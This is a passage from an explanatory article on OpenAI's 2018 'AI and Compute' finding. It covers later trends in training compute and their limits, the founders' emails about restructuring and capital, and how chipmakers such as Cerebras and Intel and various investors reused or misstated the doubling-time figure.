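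Grok 4 also came close to a milestone that Carey set out in 2018. Carey took the median of several estimates of how much computation it takes to simulate a human brain and multiplied it by eighteen years to represent a childhood, which gave about 7 million petaflop/s-days. The 3.4-month trend would have reached that figure within three and a half years. Grok 4 used about 5.8 million, seven years after Carey wrote. The comparison is weak evidence of how capable Grok 4 is, since the estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of more than 100 billion.

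### Current growth rates

A trend fitted to many models is better evidence than comparisons between single systems. Epoch AI finds that, for language models that were among the five largest at release, training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. That means it doubled every 5.2 months (range 4.6 to 6). OpenAI's original rate of 11.5-fold a year is well above this interval.

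Training compute grew at a similar rate across a broader set of notable models. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Estimates for short periods are much less certain. For roughly two years after February 2022, the central estimate was 4.4-fold a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, which includes OpenAI's original rate. This uncertainty is one reason to distrust claims that growth has just sped up or slowed down.

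The newest data is also the least complete, because the leading developers now publish little about how they train their models. Epoch AI sometimes has to infer training compute from a model's performance. To find models that might have used more than 10^25 operations, it looked for benchmark scores that matched or beat those of the weakest models known to have used that much. Epoch AI has acknowledged that its data on closed models has been limited since early 2025.

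Some evidence suggests that growth in the largest training runs has paused again. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have risen from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations to 10^27 by about the end of 2025. But in the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. A company may well have done a larger run whose size outsiders can't estimate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions on policy questions, has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 operations before June 2027.

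Developers also had reasons to hold back. The AI publication Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that they were short of chips, and that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000. They were using a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 also gave them some reason for caution, since evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.

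Costs have risen more slowly than compute. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They spread the purchase price over the chips' useful life and included energy and staff. Epoch AI now gives a rate of 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, that implies a unit of training compute gets about 30 percent cheaper each year. Carey had expected the old trend to raise costs five- to eightfold a year, so slower compute growth has made the expense much easier to sustain.

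### What limits growth

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using better chips or running them for longer. Of the three, run length is probably the closest to its limit. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

Very long runs eventually defeat their own purpose, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of L years must start with technology that is L years old, so what it achieves is proportional to:

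L × 4.05^(−L)

This is greatest when L = 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months (uncertainty interval 6 to 14 months) for the longest sensible run. If run lengths kept growing at the same rate, they would reach that limit around May 2027 (uncertainty interval August 2025 to September 2029). In a later study with the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organization, Epoch AI expected run lengths to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year through 2030, because developers want to release new models often.

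Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. At its more recent rates, the share is nearer a fifth, because 1.4-fold growth in run length accounts for about a fifth of the doublings in fivefold growth in compute. Chips would have to supply the rest, and a larger share once runs stop getting longer.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest developers have grown faster than the supply because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, as in one Epoch AI illustration,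 they would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80 percent of the total within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

Electricity has so far slowed growth less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the highest power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI says computing capacity at the largest site has doubled even faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year. With training runs also getting 1.4 times longer each year, training compute could grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the observed rate. Sustaining this growth will take an unusual amount of power, and Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each, enough for millions of homes.

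Investors usually stop well short of the most a company or government could possibly spend, because they want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. Carey, like Lohn and Musser, considered that maximum instead. The wait also gets longer as projects get bigger, by about a year for each tenfold increase in scale, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch notes that a developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but that a large data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. On the trend as of September 2025, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035.

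Spending shows no sign of such a slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But spending cannot keep growing this fast from a base of a trillion dollars a year across the industry unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding could not sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and that it would then take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's increase. If budgets eventually grow only as fast as the economy, Epoch AI expects training compute to take more than 20 months to double, which would be slower than before deep learning.

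## Did the finding shape OpenAI's own strategy?

The finding probably had little effect on OpenAI's basic strategy. By July 2017, ten months before "AI and Compute" was published, OpenAI's founders expected to need billions of dollars for hardware and were discussing a for-profit company to raise the money. The analysis may have influenced how fast they chose to grow, and it gave them evidence to show outsiders. OpenAI's March 2019 announcement of its for-profit arm links to the analysis.

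### What Brockman told Karen Hao

The best-known account linking the trend to OpenAI's restructuring is a February 2020 MIT Technology Review article by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao reported that in March 2017 Greg Brockman and a few colleagues began drafting an internal document on how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). While studying the field, they found that the compute behind other laboratories' breakthroughs was doubling every 3.4 months. Brockman told Hao that to stay relevant, OpenAI would need enough capital to match or exceed that growth. The founders concluded that a nonprofit could not raise that much capital.

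The number in Hao's account cannot be exactly right. OpenAI's original post gave 3.5 months, and the two Go programs at the top of its chart did not appear until late 2017. Either Hao or Brockman must have taken the figure from the revised post.

Brockman's group could still have found a similar trend in early 2017, because training compute had doubled about every 3.5 months between AlexNet and Google's translation system of September 2016. If OpenAI's staff had calculated that trend in the spring of 2017, an unpublished version of the measurement would have come before the decision to restructure. The founders' messages from that year are the best way to check.

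### How compute became the priority

Many of those messages are public because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its largest early donor, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI responded by publishing emails in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) and a longer set that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). It chose and redacted the emails to support its defense that Musk had agreed it needed a for-profit company, so the selection may overstate the need for capital. But the founders wrote the emails before the lawsuit, so they were not writing to help either side.

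Not all of OpenAI's founders believed in scale at first. In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing. He thought large computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less than talented people.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. In an update to Musk and Brockman, he estimated that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster had once only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which was not much of an advantage, so academics could compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs and ordinary processors to run one experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to be competitive had grown 10- to 100-fold.

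OpenAI had seen this in its own work on the video game Dota. Its program played only a simplified one-against-one version, but each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, and adding computers kept improving the results. Sutskever expected the full five-against-five game to need experiments at least ten times larger, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

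A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer plan that closely resembles "AI and Compute". He saw good reason to believe that hardware for neural networks would become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years, which means doubling every 3.6 months. He wrote that the world was used to the "comparatively leisurely pace of Moore's Law" and was not prepared for the capabilities that faster hardware would bring. He also mentioned that Google had used a hundred times the usual compute to search for a network design, and that Facebook had efficiently spread one training run across 256 GPUs. Amodei and Hernandez later used the same two methods, architecture search and training with very large batches, to explain the growth of 2016 and 2017.

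But Sutskever was forecasting hardware speed, while Amodei and Hernandez measured how much compute researchers had used. If chips became ten times faster each year at the same price, a laboratory could keep up without spending more. "AI and Compute" instead attributed most of the growth to researchers using and paying for more chips, so budgets had to rise almost as fast as compute. Hardware improved far more slowly than Sutskever expected. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.35-fold a year, the computation a dollar buys grows about 4.5-fold in five years, compared with the 100,000-fold speedup he thought possible.

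He also expected spending to grow exponentially. The first step was to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He believed that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI gave a higher figure in its 2024 post on Musk, writing that its founders began calculating in early 2017 how much compute AGI might require and realized they would need billions of dollars a year. That calculation may have been part of the planning that Brockman described to Hao, but it concerned what a future system would need, not how fast past training runs had grown.

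Competition gave the founders another reason to want more hardware. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI could see from these figures, without any trend analysis, that 600 was too few. Its rivalry with Google also predated its interest in compute. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages.

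### The search for capital

The day after Sutskever sent his plan, Brockman met Musk to discuss merging OpenAI with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips. Sutskever had written that exclusive access to Cerebras's design, if it was real, would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. According to the news site Glitchwire, Brockman described those chips at the 2026 trial as "the compute we thought we were going to need".

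The conversation turned to OpenAI's structure. Brockman wrote that evening that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit AI research and hardware company in 2018 and, at an unspecified date, a government project.

Sutskever testified that discussion of a for-profit began with OpenAI's victory over a top Dota player in August 2017, according to *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, an Associated Press report on the trial (O'Brien, 2026). But Brockman's messages date the discussion to at least four weeks before the victory. The victory did make the matter more urgent, since Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

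The negotiations failed in September because the founders could not agree on who would control the company. Musk wanted initial control and most of the equity. Sutskever and Brockman refused in an email, fearing that Musk could end up with sole control over AGI. They also admitted in the email that they had let the idea of making money within two or three years drive their decisions, so compute was not the only attraction of a for-profit.

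After the talks failed, Brockman wrote in his private notes of 6 November 2017 that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders expected to need $10 billion eventually, and Musk warned that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that number. Musk's lawyers quoted parts of Brockman's notes in court, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer passages in reply.

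In January 2018, the founders considered raising the $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of a new digital currency, but dropped the idea within weeks. On 31 January, Brockman told Musk that potential backers were willing to donate but much more willing to invest. Altman was already working on another way to raise money. Brockman wanted OpenAI to build custom hardware and a massive data center within three years and to employ 900 people by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He still hoped OpenAI could remain a nonprofit, to keep what he called the moral high ground.

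Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. OpenAI says he told its staff they should pursue their plan to raise billions a year, but that he believed only Tesla could get that much for his own AI research. Three months later, OpenAI published "AI and Compute".

The trial did not settle why OpenAI changed its structure. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever testified that OpenAI needed "a lot of dollars" for a computer as big as the human brain. He said its appeals to donors had been reasonably successful, but the consensus was to become a for-profit, according to the press report *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He was defending a decision he had helped to make, but his explanation matches what he wrote in 2017.

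### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI's public statements lagged well behind these discussions:

| Subject | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growing about tenfold a year | July 2017, as a forecast about hardware | May 2018, as a measured trend |
| A for-profit company to raise capital | July 2017 | March 2019 |
| A need for billions of dollars | July 2017 | March 2019 |
| A move to Microsoft's computers | December 2018 | July 2019 |

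When Musk left in 2018, OpenAI said that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest (Fortune, 2019). It did not mention the failed negotiations. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources but gave no amount. In "AI and Compute", Amodei and Hernandez discussed what the largest training runs cost and how much more the world could afford. They did not say that OpenAI had spent nearly a year looking for the money to do such runs itself.

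On 17 December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough cash for about two years, even with aggressive growth, and that he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Nine days later, Musk warned Sutskever and Brockman by email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. He argued that OpenAI had no chance against Google and DeepMind without far greater resources.

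On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had created OpenAI LP, a company that could take outside investment but capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the first round. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In the announcement, *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power, alongside new algorithms, and had therefore decided to grow much faster than it first planned. It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

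The announcement links the words "computational power" to "AI and Compute", but does not name the analysis or give a doubling time. The words "experienced" and "firsthand" link to OpenAI's posts about its Dota program and its language model GPT-2. These links appear in a March 2026 copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI LP*, so OpenAI could have added them after publication, though it had no obvious reason to. They suggest that OpenAI used the analysis as supporting evidence alongside its own experience.

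The Microsoft deal followed on 22 July 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and the two companies planned to build new supercomputing systems there. OpenAI (2019) wrote that its increasingly powerful systems required "a lot of capital for computational power". It planned to raise money by licensing some of its technology, because it thought that selling a product, the most obvious way to pay for computing, would change its focus.

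Neither OpenAI's post nor the joint press release that Microsoft (2019) published mentions "AI and Compute" by name or gives a growth rate. Both make its general argument, attributing a run of breakthroughs to neural networks "coupled with increasing computational power". OpenAI's post starts the list of breakthroughs in 2012, the year of AlexNet.

One of Microsoft's reasons to invest in OpenAI was to compete with Google in AI research. According to O'Brien, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people at the company were very skeptical of the claims about AI. OpenAI told Microsoft that more data and computing would make OpenAI's systems far more powerful, but O'Brien's account of the testimony does not mention the 2018 chart.

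Altman soon spoke more openly about the need for money. In October 2019, he told a conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments when it started, but it later disclosed that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors.

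### Did the measurement change the plan?

There is a reasonable case that the finding shaped OpenAI's strategy. Brockman told Hao that the growth of compute led the founders to look for a new structure. He had helped draft the plan, so he was in a position to know, and he had no lawsuit to defend at the time. The link in the OpenAI LP announcement fits his account. If OpenAI's staff were already collecting figures on training runs in early 2017, the 2018 post was a later, polished version of work that had informed the decision.

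The emails better support the view that the analysis documented a belief the leaders already held. Sutskever's argument in June 2017 rested on the Dota experiments and on new ways to connect many chips. His July plan contains a growth rate but no dataset or fitted line, though this is only weak evidence because redactions could hide either. The timing is stronger evidence. By the time of AlphaZero, the last point on the published chart, the founders had already negotiated over a for-profit, failed to agree and started looking for money elsewhere.

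The belief may have helped to produce the analysis. Sutskever was already comparing a tenfold yearly rise with Moore's law in 2017, and OpenAI's leaders had good reason to want to know whether past growth supported such a forecast. The similarity between OpenAI's strategy and its published finding is therefore poor evidence that the finding caused the strategy. Sevilla and colleagues found nearly the same rate for the same period, which supports the measurement itself.

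The analysis could have mattered more for how fast OpenAI grew, which was still undecided in May 2018. Six months earlier, Brockman had written that more money would not speed OpenAI up. In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. But it had more direct reasons for the change. Between those two statements, its Dota program had progressed to the full five-against-five game, and GPT-2 had shown that a larger language model could write convincing text.

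Hao's later book, *Empire of AI* (2025), puts more weight on those results. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, the book argues that OpenAI's belief in scale became self-fulfilling once the company acted on it. Each new model outperformed the last, which attracted the investment for a larger one. In this account, investors were responding to working systems, which would have impressed them even if OpenAI had not published a doubling time.

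OpenAI also did not keep up with the trend after Microsoft invested in it. GPT-3, released ten months after the deal, used a small fraction of the compute that the 3.4-month doubling trend implied, and its final training run cost less than half a percent of Microsoft's investment. Brockman told Hao that the founders had meant to match or exceed the exponential growth, but within three years OpenAI had fallen far behind it and still had the largest language model in the world.

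## How did chipmakers and investors use the figure?

Chipmakers used OpenAI's figure mostly to argue that customers needed a new kind of chip. In 2019, Cerebras and Intel both used slides and press releases to present this measurement of past training runs as a statement of what the market required. The figure helped to sell their chips but could not have prompted their development, because both companies had started designing them before OpenAI published "AI and Compute". By 2024, research written for investors was using newer data.

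### The case for specialized chips

The argument is that if the compute behind leading AI systems doubles every few months, while ordinary chips take about two years to double in performance, a customer who waits for better chips will fall behind. Buying more chips helps, but chips that share a training run have to exchange results, which takes up more of their time as their number grows. A processor designed only for neural networks should do more useful arithmetic per chip, so the customer needs fewer chips.

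Cerebras, the start-up that OpenAI's founders had considered merging with in 2017, made this case in detail at a summer school on supercomputing. In *The Parallel Computing Revolution Is Only Half Over*, Schreiber (2019), an engineer at the company, estimated that the fastest scientific machines had become a billion times faster between 1975 and 2019. Higher clock speeds, meaning more steps per second on each processor, accounted for a factor of ten, and doing more work in parallel accounted for the rest. For much of that time, each new generation of transistors also made circuits about 40 percent faster without raising a chip's power consumption. That stopped between 2005 and 2007, when transistors had become so small that they leaked current. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they had to find better uses for them.

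Schreiber put an ordinary processor at about 1 trillion operations per second, a GPU at 10 trillion and a chip adapted to AI at 100 trillion. Even an AI chip took days to train a common image classifier, so Cerebras built the largest chip ever made. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon and cut them apart. Cerebras left them joined, with 400,000 small processors and 18 gigabytes of memory, so that data seldom had to leave the chip. It also designed the processors to skip multiplications by zero. In its launch announcement, Cerebras wrote that 50 to 98 percent of the data in deep learning is often zeros, and that GPUs waste computation by multiplying them anyway.

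This was a reasonable engineering case, but OpenAI's figure supports it less than it seems to. A better design gives a one-time gain, while keeping up with the trend requires a new gain every few months. At a 3.5-month doubling time, Schreiber's tenfold step from a GPU to an AI chip would cover less than a year of growth. When Cerebras launched its first computer in November 2019, it wrote that researchers needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing capability. Even a thousandfold gain would cover only 35 months of growth at that rate of doubling.

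The 300,000-fold rise had also come mostly from researchers buying more chips, so it showed how much customers could increase training compute with existing hardware.

The chip start-up Cerebras (2022) argued that adding more chips was reaching its limit as a way to increase training compute. According to its analysis of published speed tests, it took about 500 chips to speed up training 100- to 160-fold, so each chip delivered only 20 to 32 percent of its potential. These losses made large clusters expensive, but developers still built them. By one estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

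By Schreiber's own account, computer designers tried many specialized architectures in the 1980s, but cheap mass-market processors drove them out in the 1990s because mass-market sales paid for faster improvement. Nvidia's GPUs had a similar advantage over a start-up's products, which was another reason for caution.

### How "used" became "needed"

Schreiber linked to OpenAI's post and gave its original numbers of 300,000-fold growth since 2012 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law. But he called this growth in "compute demand", which suggests that buyers wanted that much more compute. OpenAI's fifteen selected projects cannot show that.

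In *The Great Divergence*, an article for the chipmaker MediaTek, Chang traces the 18-month doubling period to the Intel executive David House. House estimated that computing performance would double about every 18 months, faster than the number of transistors, because designs and clock speeds were improving too. People later conflated the two rates, as did OpenAI's original post, and Schreiber copied the comparison from that post.

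Later in August 2019, Cerebras made a broader claim at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. In *Wafer-Scale Deep Learning*, it called deep learning the most important computational workload of our time and wrote that "this workload grew 300,000x" between 2012 and 2018. It gave no source, and it reused the slide in *Building a Wafer-Scale Deep Learning Chip*. Read literally, the claim is that all the world's deep learning had grown 300,000-fold. OpenAI had made no such estimate, and its figure excluded inference. A few slides later, Cerebras listed the specialized chips developed for signal processing, network traffic and graphics. It put three question marks next to neural networks, then introduced its own design.

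A different mistake appears in insideHPC's *The Parallel Computing Revolution Is Only Half Over* (2020), the trade site's introduction to a video of Schreiber's talk. It states that AI computing was growing "25,000X faster than Moore's law at its peak". The number comes from dividing the 300,000-fold growth in AI computing by the 12-fold growth that OpenAI's original post gave for an 18-month doubling time. This compares total growth over more than five years, not growth rates. A quantity that doubles every 3.5 months doubles about five times as often as one that doubles every 18 months.

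Intel presented the figure as something its customers needed. On 12 November 2019, Intel (2019) announced that its Nervana AI processors were in production, and wrote that its customers' most advanced training needs "call for performance to double every 3.5 months". It added that breakthroughs of that kind would happen only with a range of AI products like Intel's. The press release does not mention OpenAI, but 3.5 months is the doubling time in OpenAI's original post. Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products group, told the launch audience that existing architectures could not meet such demand efficiently, according to AIwire's *Intel AI Summit* (2019). But he also said that most businesses were starting with small models that typically needed no special hardware, and that the enormous ones came from a few "super users", generally cloud companies.

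Rao's accompanying slides, *AI Delivered at Intel Scale*, gave a growth rate of about tenfold a year, but for the number of parameters in a model rather than training compute. Training compute also depends on the number of examples, so it need not grow at the same rate as the parameter count. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Shares Details on Movidius Keem Bay, Other A.I. Hardware* repeated Intel's claim that model complexity was doubling every 3.5 months, from AlexNet's 26 million parameters in 2012 to 100 billion in a 2019 language system. Those numbers imply growth of only 3.3-fold a year. Doubling every 3.5 months for seven years would have produced a model with more than 400 trillion parameters. The 26 million figure may belong to ResNet, a 2015 system on the same slide, which would raise the growth rate to about eightfold a year.

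Intel also saw "a long runway" for models to keep growing about tenfold a year, according to ServeTheHome (2019), a site that reviews server hardware. OpenAI had said only that past trends could not show how long the growth in compute would continue. By the time of Intel's forecast, the record for training compute had hardly moved in the two years since AlphaGo Zero.

| Date | Source | Figure | Claim it supported | What dropped out |
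|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Schreiber | 300,000-fold; 3.5 months | Training needs specialized processors | OpenAI measured compute used, not demand |
| August 2019 | Cerebras | 300,000-fold | Deep learning needs its own kind of chip | The figure covered a few large training runs |
| November 2019 | Intel | 3.5 months | Customers need a range of products like Intel's | The figure described past growth |
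| November 2019 | Rao | About tenfold a year | Models are outgrowing existing hardware | OpenAI counted operations, not parameters |
| January 2020 | insideHPC | 300,000-fold; "25,000X faster" | AI needs the largest chip ever built | A ratio of totals is not a ratio of speeds |

### Extending the line

By 2021, some in the industry claimed even faster growth than OpenAI had. In an August 2021 article on Cerebras, The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-end computing, proposed an "ML's Law" under which models double in complexity every two months, and said there was "no sign of slowing". It cited three language models: one from 2018 that took 9 petaflop/s-days to train, one from 2019 that took 900, and one from 2020 that took 25,000.

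The first and last of these do imply a doubling time of about two months. But the 2018 model, Google's BERT, used only about 1/200 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had a year earlier. A line that starts with BERT therefore mostly measures how fast language models caught up with an existing record. The last point is also doubtful, since it is about seven times the training compute of GPT-3, the record-holder at the time. The Next Platform extended the line to 2025, concluded that training would need an "insane" number of GPUs, and suggested that only wafer-sized chips, which Cerebras alone made, might keep up.

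By then, Cerebras was citing growth in model size, rather than training compute, as its evidence. In a technical paper on its new system, Cerebras wrote that leading language models had grown a thousandfold in two years and that "we expect this trend to continue". It designed the system to store up to 120 trillion parameters, nearly 700 times as many as GPT-3 has. At that rate, models would have grown from GPT-3's size to 120 trillion parameters in just under two years, but the largest model on Cerebras's 2022 chart had one trillion parameters.

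Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, could gain from the growth of AI whichever chip design won. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told an industry forum in July 2018 that AI needed a thousandfold increase in performance per watt, according to the company's *SEMICON West 2024 Technology Breakfast* (2024). To get there, he proposed a "new playbook" of new architectures, materials and packaging, much of which would require new manufacturing equipment.

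The company supported this pitch with forecasts of electricity use. Applied Materials (2019) warned that AI data centers could consume more than 10 percent of the world's electricity by 2025. Bloomberg's *Chip Industry Sees Danger of AI in Explosion of Electricity Use* reported a later version of the forecast, in which the share used by data centers of all kinds would rise from 2 percent to 15 percent by 2025. The share did not rise that far. A more recent white paper by Bajikar, Shah and colleagues, *Sustainable Energy Abundance for AI*, still put it at 2 percent and forecast 12 percent by 2030.

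In the same white paper, Bajikar and colleagues wrote that training compute had risen more than 10,000-fold in four years, citing Stanford University's 2024 report on AI. That is tenfold a year, almost the rate that "AI and Compute" had found for 2012 to 2017. Applied had given its investors the same 10,000-fold rise in July 2024, but over five years, which lowers the rate to 6.3-fold a year. At Epoch AI's rate for the largest language models, compute would have grown only about 600-fold in four years. Bajikar and colleagues also claimed that the cost of training had risen even faster than compute, but Cottier and colleagues found that it grew only 2.4-fold a year.

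### What investors used

*Why AI Workloads Require New Computing Architectures* (Bajikar, 2018) summarized a presentation that Applied Materials gave on 30 May 2018, within two weeks of OpenAI's post, at a New York conference run by New Street Research, a firm that advises investors. The post may not have influenced the presentation, because Bajikar dated the company's work on the subject to the previous July.

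After GPT-3 appeared, writers could cite a single famous model instead of a trend. When the British start-up Graphcore announced its second AI chip in July 2020, Fortune (2020) reported that the company had designed it for very large models, and gave OpenAI's latest language model as an example. One model is easier for a business reader to grasp than a doubling time, but it is weaker evidence about the market because it shows only that one laboratory had trained such a model.

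Investors could get better growth rates once Epoch AI began publishing them. *Cerebras* (Yung, 2024), a long profile of the company from the research arm of the venture firm Contrary, reported that training compute had grown by an average of 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI had published this rate for notable models a few months earlier. It corresponds to a doubling time of about six months and growth of about 1,200-fold over five years, less than a hundredth of the growth at OpenAI's rate.

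However, Yung wrongly attributed the newer figure of 4.1-fold growth to a thousandfold rise in parameters between 2018 and 2020. Models that grew so fast would have needed about 32 times more compute every year even if they trained on no more text. He also wrote that GPT-3 came less than six months after GPT-2 and used about 73 times as much compute, which would mean compute was doubling every month. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 but had described it by March, so the real gap was more than a year.

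The trade press made similar errors with the newer rate. Semiconductor Engineering's *GenAI’s Breakneck Pace Is Reshaping The Semiconductor Industry* states that generative AI doubles its "performance" every six months, faster than Moore's law. Six months is close to the measured doubling time for training compute, but doubling a model's training compute does not double its performance.

*Trends – Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read 2025 slide deck from the venture firm BOND, also shows how the evidence had changed. One slide attributes part of the technology industry's rising capital spending to better GPUs rather than to the needs of training. Using Nvidia's figures, BOND reported that performance had risen 225-fold between 2016 and 2024, roughly doubling every year, while the number of GPUs required had fallen to a quarter. According to the slide, a data center that could have earned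 $240,000 a year from generating text with 2016 chips could earn $7 billion with 2024 chips.

The calculation assumes that the price of a given amount of text stays the same. If competition pushed prices down as chips improved, revenue would grow far less. The source also matters, because the figures in BOND's slide came from the company selling the chips, whereas OpenAI bought chips and was describing what buyers had done.

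Hernandez had once suggested that Nvidia use OpenAI's graph, but by 2026 the company had something more direct to show investors. NVIDIA (2026) said at its annual conference that it expected at least $1 trillion of business through 2027 from two generations of its chips. Those sales could still fall through, but they reflect what customers plan to buy, which a trend in past training runs cannot show.

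Nvidia also argued that inference, not training, now defined AI. Eassa attributed progress to three "scaling laws" in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, by which more compute helps during a model's initial training, during the later training that refines it, and while it works on an answer. OpenAI's 2018 figure doesn't cover the compute a model uses to answer, so it had become a poor guide to total demand even apart from its age.

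### Did anyone act on the figure?

A company that put the figure on a slide thought it would persuade its audience. Stronger evidence that a decision depended on the figure would be something like an investment memo that used the doubling time to estimate sales. The dates suggest that most of the important decisions came before OpenAI published its analysis. Cerebras was founded two years earlier, according to AI Business' *Cerebras courts the AI market with the largest chip ever built*, and Graphcore was founded in the same year as Cerebras. Chips take years to design, and Intel (2018) was already giving updates on its Nervana processors on 23 May 2018, a week after OpenAI's post.

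Cerebras could also argue for its chips without citing OpenAI's analysis. Its November 2019 launch post contains no doubling time. Andy Hock, the company's director of product management, told AI Business that training one new model could take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing time, a problem customers could recognize from their own experience.

Some investors in these companies knew the trend firsthand because they ran laboratories that were doing some of the largest training runs in the world. Fortune (2019) reported that Cerebras had raised just over $200 million from backers, including Ilya Sutskever, who believed that size mattered in AI. According to Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip industry, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all invested in Graphcore.

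These investments also make the public argument look somewhat circular. OpenAI had cited AI-chip start-ups as a reason to expect more growth in compute, and Cerebras then cited that growth as a reason to buy its chips. But neither Sutskever nor Brockman wrote the analysis.

The figure was not a good guide to which chips would sell. Demand for AI computing grew enormously after 2018, but most of the specialist chipmakers got little of that business. *Built to Scale*, a late-2022 article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the chip start-up Mythic had run out of money and that Graphcore had lost $1 billion in value after Microsoft canceled a deal. It judged that the usual GPUs should be fine for most models. Graphcore spent $205 million in one year and had revenue of $2.7 million, according to Jon Peddie Research. It now belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank.

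Cerebras won OpenAI as a customer in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI was badly short of computing capacity for ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and wanted cheaper alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Cerebras had promised in 2019 to cut training times from weeks to hours, but OpenAI wanted its machines for inference, so that ChatGPT could answer faster.

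## How did researchers use the figure to warn about cost, energy and access?

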